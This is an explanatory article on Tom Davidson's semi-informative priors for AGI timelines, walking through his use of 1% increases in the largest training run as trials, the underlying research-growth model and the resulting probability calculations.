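# Measuring progress towards AGI by 1% increases in the largest training run

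## What is the assumption, and what question was it meant to answer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer program, or collection of programs, that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive by examining present AI systems and judging what is still missing. Others set those details aside and ask how long people have been trying, how much effort they are putting in, and how often ambitions of this kind succeed. Tom Davidson took the second approach in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He needed a way to count attempts at AGI, and one he tried was to count a new attempt each time the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system grew by 1%. This makes sense only if growth in computation is what drives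 AI progress.

### Compute and training

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses. People count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a machine.)

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the long computation that gradually adjusts these parameters so that the network makes fewer mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, it reads. A model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens takes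 about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that held the record for the largest training run when Davidson wrote, took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP by his figures, or 2,500 times as much, and cost about $4.6 million.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which often follows, the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and further training makes attempts like the higher-rated ones more likely. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Each run uses compute but doesn't change the model's parameters.

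In 2020 pretraining accounted for nearly all the compute behind a language model, so "largest training run" had a fairly clear meaning. Later stages of training have since become more important. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, attributes a growing share of recent improvement to them, according to the summary reprinted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026).

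Better methods can also substitute for compute. Algorithmic progress means improvements that let a system reach the same performance with fewer operations. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 44-fold in seven years. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A run with ten times the operations of an earlier one, and methods twice as efficient, has twenty times the effective compute. Davidson's unit counts only physical operations, so a laboratory that matched GPT-3 with a tenth of the FLOP would have made no progress by his measure.

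### One per cent of a record

Davidson calls each attempt at AGI a trial. In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in "the largest amount of compute used to develop an ...". He assumes that each increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A forecaster starts with a range of guesses about that chance and gives more weight to the lower ones as trials fail.

A trial occurs each time the largest training run to date grows by 1%, so only record-setting runs count. After GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the next trial comes when somebody develops a system using 3.03 × 10²³ FLOP. A run twice GPT-3's size would add about 70 trials and one ten times its size about 231, but a hundred more runs of the same size would add none. Davidson would have preferred to count 1% increases in the total compute used in AI research to date, but he chose the largest run because the total is harder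 to measure and forecast. In an earlier draft he counted 1% falls in the price of compute, but he dropped that measure because it left out the growth in spending.

Nothing hangs on the figure of 1%. His own calculations use steps of 0.01%, with a correspondingly smaller chance of success in each.

A good deal does hang on three claims inside the unit, which a reader can accept or reject one at a time.

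Davidson says his definition embraces the hypothesis that growth in the maximum compute behind individual systems is what moves the field towards AGI. He does not argue for this, but calls it "an interesting hypothesis to consider". Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), also lists it as an implicit assumption. The hypothesis does not require a doubling of compute to contribute as much as a doubling of research effort. Davidson roughly estimates that one doubling of all the research effort so far is worth about five and a half doublings of the largest training run, but compute was growing so fast that it could still have driven much of the progress.

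The assumption is that each 1% increase in the largest training run brings the same amount of progress towards AGI. If so, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP advances the field about as far as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the later jump takes 100,000 times as many extra operations. Davidson ties this assumption to a model of research that economists use. Someone could agree that compute is the main driver of progress but reject the assumption because they think each doubling brings a little less progress than the one before.

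The assumption is that each 1% increase in the largest training run has an equal chance of producing AGI. This does not follow from each increase being equal progress. Suppose someone climbing a staircase in the dark is sure it has at most a hundred steps. The steps are all the same height, but each one that isn't the last makes it more likely that the next one will be. Davidson accepts that this reasoning can apply to AI. Some people are confident that AGI will arrive by the time a training run uses as much computation as all of animal evolution, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Each increase that fails to produce AGI should make them think the next is more likely to succeed, and Davidson recommends a different probability distribution for them. His own is for people who can't name an upper limit. For them, a long run of failures is a reason to think AGI is harder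 than they had supposed.

He uses the trials as a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over the total compute AGI will take, not as a literal description of AI research. He argues that the distribution is reasonable for somebody deeply unsure of the answer. To refute him, a critic has to show that the resulting probabilities are unreasonable. It is not enough to point out that AGI could hardly have come from the first 1% increase, or that it will need several breakthroughs in sequence.

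### Where the premise came from

For the claim that compute drives progress, Davidson points to two earlier texts.

In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a subject, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the exponential fall in the cost of computation. Hand-built knowledge helps at first but later holds a system back, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

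Sutton compared kinds of method but did not quantify the returns to compute, so his argument falls some way short of Davidson's unit. He was also writing about more than training. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search during play, which would now be called inference, and learning had a minor role.

The other text is the OpenAI paper with the six-operations rule. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error falls smoothly, along a simple curve, as compute, data and parameters grow together. The pattern held as compute increased by a factor of 100 million. The paper reports measurements, whereas Sutton's essay interprets history, and it bears more directly on whether percentages are the right scale. But it measured error in predicting text, which is very different from the chance of AGI.

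### The view from 1956

The assumption was meant to help answer a question about an imaginary person. Davidson supposes that this person went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which people usually treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year the person receives the latest figures for the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and compute, and learns that AGI has not arrived. The question is what probability the person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year.

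Davidson mostly uses 2036 as the later year to allow comparison with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

The isolated person is allowed to know that AI is a serious scientific field that explicitly aims to build AGI, that science and engineering have produced many impressive technologies, that most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, and how the inputs have grown and will probably keep growing.

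What the person may not know is anything about what AI systems can do. Davidson rules out the achievements and the methods of AI research, and with them every comparison between machines and people. He also rules out:

- estimates of how far along the road to AGI the field has come
- estimates of how much computation AGI would take
- analogies between the design of AI systems and the brain
- AI researchers' own opinions about dates
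- physical limits and theorems from computer science

Davidson's rules exclude even the argument that AGI could not arrive before 2023 because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near it. GPT-3 enters the calculation as a number of FLOP, regardless of how well it writes. Leading systems have since reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to the summary in *AI Safety*, but under these rules that would not affect the calculation either.

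Davidson left out the detailed evidence because he wanted a prior, which is a probability to hold before looking at that evidence and to adjust afterwards. In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, the post announcing the work, Davidson (2021) warned that the framework does not give an all-things-considered probability. The adjustment can be large. If someone judges from the state of the art that AGI will not come before the end of 2025, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 drops from 8% to 4.6%. He also grants that such a prior is of little use when the excluded evidence is reliable and informative. For example, nobody needs a prior for the release date of the next iPhone after the company has announced it.

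Compute is a poor fit for the thought experiment as a unit of progress. A person cut off since 1956 would have no particular reason to single out the largest training run from the other figures in the yearly message. People learned how much compute matters by doing AI research, and the isolated person is supposed to lack that kind of knowledge. In the footnotes to the version that Open Philanthropy first posted, Davidson deals with this by treating the premise as an extra fact given to the isolated person. He does the same with the knowledge that AI would last as a serious field, since in 1956 it might have been a passing fad.

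Davidson relaxes his rules further when he sets the chance of success per trial. He relies partly on estimates of the computation in a human brain and in evolution as guides to how much compute AGI might need, even though his own list of exclusions includes estimates of AGI's compute requirements. He acknowledges that this "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". The compute forecast therefore seems to be a hybrid that uses more inside knowledge of AI than the framing suggests.

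### Two rival units

Compute was one of three ways of counting that Davidson tried. The simplest treats each calendar year of research since 1956 as a trial. Another counts researcher-years, a researcher-year being one person's work for one year, and scores a trial whenever the total so far grows by 1%. His estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 differ a good deal between them:

| One trial | Low | Central | High |
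|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figures climb because the inputs were growing quickly. The number of calendar years between 2020 and 2036 is fixed at sixteen, but the number of AI researchers was rising by about 11% a year on his preferred measure. The long-run average for American research as a whole is 4.3%, so researcher-year trials were coming faster in AI than in an ordinary field. Compute was growing faster still, because its price was falling while developers spent more on it.

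The gap between 8% and 15% also comes from the choice of start date, which has little to do with compute as such. For calendar years and researcher-years, the central estimates count every failure since 1956. For compute, Davidson gives half the weight to a much later start, around the time when enough computation to run a human brain first became affordable. A later start leaves far fewer failures to lower the estimate. Before he added the later start and the comparisons with biology, his central figure for compute was about 10%, not much above the figure for researcher-years.

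He never based the forecast on compute alone. His overall central estimate of 8% gives the three units equal initial weights of 30% each and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. His most aggressive estimate, 18%, gives compute trials a weight of 40%, and his most cautious, 1%, gives them none.

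## Why would progress go by percentages of compute?

The number of scientists grew exponentially through the twentieth century, yet technology improved at a roughly steady rate. Davidson takes a model that economists use to fit this pattern and replaces the number of researchers with the amount of compute. He then derives the rule that each 1% increase in the largest training run has the same chance of producing AGI. The algebra takes only a few lines, so whether the rule is right depends mainly on the premises.

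### The derivation

The original model, which Davidson credits to the economist Charles Jones (1995), is:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a positive constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how earlier progress affects present research. The same number of researchers achieves more if φ is above zero, because earlier discoveries help, and less if φ is below zero, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

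In the compute version, A is the level of AI technology and C is the compute of the largest training run so far. The growth of C takes the place of the researchers:

dA/dt = δ × (dC/dt) × A^φ

Both sides contain a rate of change over time, so time cancels out and leaves dA/dC = δ × A^φ. Dividing by A^φ and integrating from a point where A and C were both close to zero gives:

A^(1−φ) / (1−φ) = δ × C

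Rearranged, with k standing for a constant, this becomes:

A = k × C^m, where m = 1/(1−φ)

So the level of AI technology, A, is proportional to C^m, where C is compute. A 1% increase in C multiplies A by 1.01^m, however large C already is.

Davidson works through the case φ = 0.5 for researcher-years, and the arithmetic is the same for compute. In this case m is 2, so A grows with the square of C. A 1% increase in compute therefore raises A by 2.01% (1.01² = 1.0201), which is two successive increases of 1%. The same increase in compute would raise A by 1% if φ were 0, and by about 0.5% if φ were −1.

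Now suppose that every 1% increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI. With φ at 0.5, every compute trial contains two such increases. Another value of φ would give a different number, but that number would be the same for every trial, so all compute trials would still have an equal chance of producing AGI.

This works without knowing the value of φ, because φ only changes m, and m only multiplies a chance that was already unknown. But φ does have to stay constant from 1956 to AGI. That is a strong assumption, since by Davidson's figures the largest training run had already grown by more than 15 orders of magnitude by 2020.

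The starting point also matters a little. If AI technology had already reached some level before anyone spent compute on it, the earliest 1% increases would bring less progress than later ones, until C had grown so large that the initial level made little difference. For researcher-years, Davidson handles this by assuming that the field was already growing steadily by 1956.

### What has to be true

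Record compute is the only input in the equation. Researchers, data and better algorithms don't appear, except so far as they are part of A itself. This is a strong simplification, and Davidson doesn't hold to it elsewhere. When he compares the value of research and compute, he uses a formula in which both contribute:

A = R^α × C^β

R is the total of researcher-years so far, and α and β are constants. In this formula a 1% increase in compute still raises A by a fixed percentage if R is held fixed, but R grows. Suppose it grows by 11% a year, the rate Davidson prefers for AI. Each compute trial then comes with about 0.15% more researcher-years if the record doubles every year, and about 1.5% more if it takes ten years to double. The slower trials contain ten times as much extra research, so they ought to have a better chance of producing AGI. The chance per trial is constant only if research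 and compute grow in step, or if research hardly matters.

As a remedy, Davidson suggests that future work could count 1% increases in a combination of labour and compute, but he didn't build a forecast on this. The combined formula still assumes that 1% more compute produces the same percentage of progress regardless of the number of researchers, and he notes that his comparison of the two inputs doesn't hold if this is false.

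The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from research by people. Davidson cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2017) and a 2019 book by Vollrath for the finding that the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives that rate as δ × L × A^(φ−1). If φ were 1, the rate would be proportional to the number of researchers, so it should have risen with that number. For it to stay roughly constant, each researcher must add a smaller percentage to technology as A rises, which means φ is below 1. For example, if the number of researchers grew by 4% a year and technology by 2%, φ would be −1.

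Davidson applies the same restriction to compute without separate evidence. That may be right, but the mechanisms differ. For human research, φ reflects how much researchers learn from their predecessors and how quickly they run out of easy ideas. For compute, it reflects how much more or less an extra operation achieves when AI technology is already advanced. Better training methods would raise φ because they get more out of each operation. An AI system that could improve the training of its successors would raise it further, but we can't tell by how much from a century of data on human laboratories. At φ = 1, equal percentages of compute no longer bring equal percentages of progress, so the unit fails. Above 1, the equation implies that A becomes infinite at a finite amount of compute.

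Economists can check their version because they can measure A. They estimate productivity from what an economy produces and what it uses up, so a 1% increase in technology has a definite meaning. AI has no agreed measure of A, which is a problem for the remaining premise, that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of yielding AGI.

Davidson calls this premise "not a trivial claim" and gives two reasons for it. First, he is unsure what order of magnitude of progress AGI requires, and assigning equal chances to equal percentage increases expresses that uncertainty. Second, it seems to him that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each successive 1% improvement in technology, whereas they should if later improvements contributed more than earlier ones.

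The second ground is hard to assess without a scale for A. Squaring all the values of A would change nothing, because equal percentage increases would still be equal percentage increases. Taking logarithms would turn them into equal absolute increases, so the premise would imply something different about the world. In practice, accepting the premise means choosing a scale on which it holds and then hoping that the growth equation is true on the same scale. So the derivation shows that Davidson's unit is consistent with a respectable model of research, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that AI follows that model.

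### Why not count operations?

If a trial were a fixed increase in the record rather than a percentage increase, later growth would contain far more trials. With trials of 10²⁰ FLOP, growth from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP would contain nine, and growth from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would contain 900,000. Any doubling of the record would contain as many trials as all of history before it.

Davidson rejects this mainly because it makes a forecaster far too confident about how much compute AGI needs. He says it puts almost all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude. With his usual settings, the probability of success within n trials is very nearly n/(n + M), where M is the median number of trials. If the median is 10²⁷ FLOP, the probability reaches 10% at about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 90% at 9 × 10²⁷, so 80% of the probability lies within a factor of 81. But the biological comparisons Davidson considers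 range from 10²⁴ FLOP, for the computation in a human brain over 30 years, to 10⁴¹ for animal evolution.

The range of likely dates is also narrow. Davidson finds that when inputs grow exponentially, fixed increases put most of the probability within a period of about 20 years. If compute for the largest training run grew tenfold every two years, it would grow by a factor of 81 in less than four years.

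If each trial were a fixed increase in compute, failure would also stop lowering the forecast. If the record doubled every year, each year would bring as many trials as all the years before it, so the estimated chance of AGI in the coming year would climb towards one half and stay there. Davidson found the same behaviour when he modelled researchers this way. Even after 1,000 or a million years of failure, the estimated chance for the next year was as high as ever. When he counted percentage increases instead, the chance declined as the failures mounted.

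Fixed increases would be the right unit if φ were exactly 1, but Davidson says there is no empirical support for that. They would also be right if φ were 0 and each absolute increase in A had the same chance of success. He finds this unappealing too, because each successive 1% of progress would then be more likely than the last to produce AGI.

Percentages have the opposite fault of making the forecast too vague. The formula n/(n + M) still applies, but n now counts 1% increases, so the factor of 81 between the 10% and 90% points applies to orders of magnitude. If the median lies ten orders of magnitude above the starting point, the probability reaches 10% after about one order of magnitude and doesn't reach 90% until after ninety. A forecast about a training run of 10¹¹¹ FLOP has no practical use. A ceiling would fix this, but Davidson's distribution is for people who can't name one, and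 for them vagueness is probably the lesser mistake.

### Only the logarithm matters

The number of compute trials between a record of C₁ and a later record of C₂ is:

ln(C₂/C₁) / ln(1.01)

The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, so equal ratios of compute give equal numbers of trials. The count depends on the size of the step:

| Size of one step | Steps in a doubling | Steps in a tenfold increase |
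|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,027 |
| 1% | 69.7 | 231 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 3.3 |

The forecast is the same in every row, provided the chance per step changes to match the step size. A 5% chance of AGI from a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 4,500 for each 1% step, or 1 in 450,000 for each 0.01% step. Davidson reports that his results for different step sizes agree to two significant figures as long as there are more than five steps before the present and more than five between the present and the forecast date. In the limit of very small steps, the chance of AGI from a small increase in compute from C₁ to C₂ is proportional to ln(C₂/C₁).

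The provision about matching chances matters because some traditional methods give the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its size. Applied to years of AI research, that would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years. Applied to months, it would have implied 99% over the same ten years, only because the trials were shorter. Davidson avoids this by first fixing the chance over a longer period, then calculating the chance for a single step from it.

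Because only ratios count, the unit of compute doesn't matter. An error that doubled every estimate of training compute since 1956 would not change the number of trials.

The count of 1% increases can't start from zero compute, because the first training run in history would then contain infinitely many trials. Davidson therefore starts from the amount of compute that one dollar bought in 1956 and assumes this was too little for AGI. The choice is arbitrary but makes fairly little difference. Moving the start by a factor of ten adds or removes 231 trials out of more than 3,400, and starting at $10 or $100 instead raises his estimate for 2036 by about one or two percentage points.

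### Repeats, leaps and standstills

Only the size of a training run counts, so a new method that produces a much better system adds no trials if its run only equals the record. A run ten times the size of the record adds 231 trials, even if its developers carry it out badly.

The 231 trials also happen all at once. Only the final system is built, so nobody learns anything from the 230 intermediate ones. A laboratory that reached the same size in 1% steps would have 231 experiments to learn from, but its count would also be 231. This is because time cancels out in the derivation, so a given increase in compute brings the same progress whether it takes a month or twenty years. Davidson acknowledges that his researcher-year unit omits the benefit of spreading work over time, and the compute unit omits it too.

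He had wanted to count the total compute used in AI research, which would have given repeated runs some credit. The record for the largest training run is a fair substitute as long as the two grow together. If both double every year, each yields about 70 trials a year. But if laboratories stopped enlarging their biggest runs and did more runs of the same size instead, the total could keep doubling while the record stayed the same. Over ten years, the total would then yield 697 trials and the record none.

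The substitution also changes what happens when effort levels off. In Jones's model, a field with a fixed number of researchers keeps making progress. The same would be true if C were total compute and the field used the same amount every year, because dC/dt would be that annual amount. With the record as C, training at a constant scale makes dC/dt zero, and progress stops. No more trials occur, so the estimated chance of AGI in every later year is zero. Trials based on researcher-years would only become less frequent after a plateau, and in the long run one would occur each time the age of the field grew by 1%.

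Whether AI would stall without larger training runs is an empirical question. Davidson's rule counts no progress without them, but that result comes from a choice about how to measure progress. Economists' evidence about research doesn't support it and, if anything, points the other way, since a research staff of fixed size keeps making discoveries.

### Steps that have to come in order

A more basic objection is that AGI probably requires several advances, some of which depend on others. No number of lamp makers could have produced an electric light before anyone had a source of current. Similarly, a 1% increase in compute in 1957 had no chance of producing AGI, so it looks absurd to give it the same chance as a 1% increase in 2020.

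Davidson agrees that early success was close to impossible. His simplest answer is to start counting later, say in 1966, but he admits that this isn't fully satisfactory, since the true probability would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in one year. He also built two alternative models to see how much the simplification matters. In the conjunctive model, AGI consists of several independent tasks and arrives when the last is complete. In the sequential model, the steps must be completed in a fixed order, with at most one per trial. Each task or step has its own unknown difficulty.

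Both models behave as the objection says they should. The chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. The surprise is how little difference this makes later on. After about 35 years the conjunctive model and the simple one differ by less than a factor of two in the chance they give to the next year. In simulations of the sequential model the same was true after about 50 years. The table gives the resulting probabilities of AGI by 2036 for the conjunctive model. Each column starts from a different chance of AGI in the first year under the simple model:

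| Number of tasks | First-year chance 1/50 | First-year chance 1/300 | First-year chance 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (simple model) | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Adding tasks raises the probability, contrary to what most people who make the objection would expect, because Davidson holds the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed, at 25% in his central case. With a single task, this requires a 1/300 chance of completing it in the first year. With two tasks, he raises the figure to 1/100 for each, so that each has about a 50% chance of being complete within the century and the two together about 25%. With ten tasks, it is 1/17 for each. More tasks therefore don't make AGI harder overall in these comparisons, but move probability from the early decades to the later ones.

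Davidson responds that he had already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose a figure as low as 1/300. Someone who hadn't would also need to lower the chance over 100 years, and then the results may no longer agree. In one case he describes, the starting figure is 1/1000, AGI requires 100 independent tasks, and the chance over 500 years is held fixed instead. AGI then has a negligible chance of arriving within a century. He thinks it unreasonable to be confident of this but reasonable to give it some weight.

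The models also have to leave open how many steps remain. Under them, 99 of 100 tasks might be complete by 2020, with the last about to be completed. Leaving this open makes them agree with the simple model. It is reasonable for Davidson's imaginary forecaster, who has had no news of what AI can do, but not for anyone who has had such news. Davidson calculated the probability of AGI by 2036 if each remaining task had a 50% chance of success in its first year and is still incomplete after 64 years of effort. The probability is 20% with one task left, 4% with two, 0.8% with three and 0.03% with five.

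Those last figures depend heavily on the tasks being independent, which Davidson himself calls fairly unrealistic. Under this model, solving 997 of 1,000 tasks would not make success on the other three any more likely. In reality, a method that solves many problems tends to be promising for the next one. The fall from 20% to 0.03% therefore overstates the objection, but it does show that knowledge of the remaining steps can change the estimate by far more than a factor of two.

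Davidson doubts that the need for several steps could plausibly keep the probability of AGI very low for more than 60 years. He says it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to claim that AGI took too many steps to finish by 2020. A sceptic can reject this judgement about AI. Davidson also says that he examined only a few kinds of sequential model, and that the results of others might differ more from those of his own model.

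These comparisons are also harder to apply to compute. Davidson ran them with calendar years as the trials, and over 50 years researchers have 50 chances to learn from earlier work. Compute trials can arrive hundreds at a time. If one step could follow another at each 1% increase, a single tenfold leap would leave room for 231 steps, although researchers would have seen the result of only one run. Half the weight in Davidson's central compute estimate also goes to counts that begin very late, around 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that much compute, which is some 570 trials later. A late start makes sense if the other necessary advances were already in place and the field needed more compute. If they weren't, the count begins while the chance of success is still very low, and the agreement within a factor of two may not hold yet.

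## How does a count of 1% increases become a probability of AGI?

The number of compute trials since 1956 measures how much the largest training run has grown. To turn that number into a probability of AGI, a forecaster also needs a starting estimate of the chance that a trial produces AGI and a rule for lowering that estimate as trials fail. Davidson adapts a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

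### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the count, one with a sunrise and one without.

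Every year so far has failed to produce AGI. Under the rule, after N failed years, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(N + 2). Davidson counts 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, which makes the chance 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036.

He rejects this figure because Laplace's rule starts from too high a probability. Before any trials N is zero, so a forecaster using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. With compute trials, the rule gives an even less plausible result, a 50% chance that spending $1.01 on computation instead of $1 would produce AGI. People knew before AI research began that ambitious research projects rarely succeed at the first attempt. Laplace's rule leaves that knowledge out, so only past failures lower the probability, and the forecast for 2036 comes out too high.

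### Starting from a lower chance

The remedy is to pretend that more failures happened before the count began. Davidson calls these pretended failures virtual failures, and the pretended successes virtual successes. Laplace's rule has one of each. With one virtual success and β (beta) virtual failures, the chance of success on the first trial is 1/(β + 1), which the forecaster can make as small as they like by raising β.

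The calculation uses a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value of the unknown chance p is. With one virtual success and β virtual failures, the height of the curve at p is β(1 − p)^(β−1). If β is 1, the curve is flat, as Laplace assumed. If β is 1,000, there is about a 99% probability that p is below 0.5%. Each real failure counts the same as a virtual one, so after n real failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(β + n + 1).

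The chance that the next m trials all fail is a product of m fractions:

(β+n)/(β+n+1) × (β+n+1)/(β+n+2) × … × (β+n+m−1)/(β+n+m)

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves (β+n)/(β+n+m). The probability that AGI arrives somewhere in those m trials is therefore:

P = m / (β + n + m)

With β = 1, n = 64 and m = 16 this gives 16/81, which is the 20% from Laplace's rule.

Before any trial has failed, the chance of success within the first β trials is one half, so choosing β means choosing the median number of trials that AGI will take.

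The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success per trial. Suppose the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success and then 100 trials fail. The estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/300 with half a virtual success, 1/1100 with a tenth, and only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the last two changes unreasonable and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. He mostly uses 1, partly because it keeps the formula simple.

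### What was the chance in 1956?

Nobody can directly estimate the chance that a 1% increase in compute produces AGI, so Davidson starts with the chance that one calendar year of research produces it and converts that into a chance per 1% increase.

To estimate the chance of AGI in a calendar year, he looks at how often people achieve comparable things. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes overstates how often such efforts succeed, his conservative estimate is a 25% chance within a century, or about 1/300 in the first year. His optimistic estimate is 1/50. Other comparisons mostly limit how high the figure can go. Developments that transformed work and society have been so rare that he puts the chance below 1/130. Notable mathematical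 conjectures are proved at a rate of about one in 170 a year, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. This estimate is the forecast's most important input and its least supported. He calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

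A chance of 1/300 makes β equal to 299 years. The conversion to researcher-years assumes that counting researcher-years should give the same forecast as counting calendar years if AI research had grown at a typical pace. Davidson takes the typical pace to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research. At that rate, each year contains ln(1.043)/ln(1.01), or 4.23, increases of 1%, so 299 years contain 1,265 of them.

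What remains is to convert research into compute.

### How much compute is a doubling of research worth?

Davidson defines X as the number of doublings of the largest training run that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of all the researcher-years so far. If X is 5, doubling the researcher-years is equivalent to increasing the largest training run 32-fold (five doublings).

His estimate comes from OpenAI's analysis of ImageNet, in which the compute required fell 44-fold over seven years, or 5.5 halvings. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research was equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. Seven years of 11% growth is slightly more than one doubling, which lowers X to 5.2. His central forecast uses 5.

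This is thin evidence for an important number, because it comes from a single test of image recognition. A different rate of algorithmic progress would change X in proportion. Davidson points out that the measurement leaves out some of researchers' work, such as inventing new kinds of network, and that including it would make X larger. However, the estimate attributes the whole gain to additional research. Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, and if part of the gain is due to compute, X is smaller.

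Economists would describe X as a ratio of two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. In Davidson's formula combining research, R, and compute, C, the elasticities are the exponents a and b:

A = R^a × C^b

One doubling of research multiplies the level of AI technology, A, by 2^a, and X doublings of compute multiply it by 2^(bX). These are equal when bX = a, so:

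X = a/b

A footnote in Davidson's report mistakenly prints this fraction with compute in the numerator. We can tell that his results use the correct version because a larger X, which makes compute worth less, lowers his forecasts.

### The central case, step by step

With X = 5, the 1,265 research trials become 6,325 compute trials. This number is β, so the first compute trial had about a 1 in 6,326 chance of producing AGI.

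GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost $4.6 million, or one dollar for every 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Davidson assumes that the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude since 1956, so a dollar at that time bought about 6.5 × 10⁵ FLOP. The growth from there to GPT-3 is a factor of 4.6 × 10¹⁷. The number of failed trials is therefore:

n = ln(4.6 × 10¹⁷) / ln(1.01) ≈ 4,087

For the years to 2036 he assumes that the price falls by two more orders of magnitude. He then considers two levels of spending on the largest training run. The cautious one is $100 million, which would buy 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and add 772 trials to the count. The aggressive one is $100 billion, which would buy a thousand times as much and add 1,466. (The heading over his aggressive results says $100 million by mistake.) The formula gives:

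- $100 million: 772 / (6,325 + 4,087 + 772) = 6.9%
- $100 billion: 1,466 / (6,325 + 4,087 + 1,466) = 12.3%

Davidson reports 6.9% and 12%, and averages them to 9.5%.

A typical field, growing at 4.3% a year, would make progress worth about 21 compute trials a year. The 4,087 trials up to 2020 are therefore worth 193 years of typical research, although only 64 years had passed. The sixteen years to 2036 are worth 36 years if spending reaches $100 million and 69 if it reaches $100 billion. The forecast from calendar years alone was 4%, and the forecast from compute is higher only because it counts more years of research in the same period. The extra years counted before 2020 partly offset this, because a project that has failed for 193 years looks harder than one that has failed for 64.

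The same tension limits how much X matters:

| X | β | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,265 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 6,325 | 7% | 12% |
| 10 | 12,650 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

A tenfold change in X changes the forecast by a factor of less than three. If X is 1, compute is so valuable that AGI had a 76% chance of arriving by 2020, and the fact that it didn't is strong evidence that AGI is hard. However optimistic the starting estimate, the forecast is at most 16% with cautious spending and 26% with aggressive spending, because 4,087 increases of 1% have already failed to produce AGI.

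There is no such limit in the other direction. With X at 5 and $100 million of spending, a calendar-year chance of 1/100 gives an 11% probability of AGI by 2036, 1/1000 gives 3% and 1/3000 gives 1.1%. A forecaster who thought in 1956 that AGI would take thousands of years can still think it unlikely by 2036, mostly because of that starting estimate and only slightly because of the failure to build AGI so far.

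The other settings affect the forecasts less. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the two central figures to about 4.9% and 8.8%. Assuming that research fields typically grow by 8.6% a year would nearly double β, which has about the same effect as setting X to 10. The fall in the cost of compute since 1956 is also uncertain. Davidson's report gives it as 11 orders of magnitude in the main text and 13.5 in a footnote. Using the footnote's figure would add nearly 600 failed trials but lower the forecasts only to 6.6% and 11.8%.

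### Brains and evolution as yardsticks

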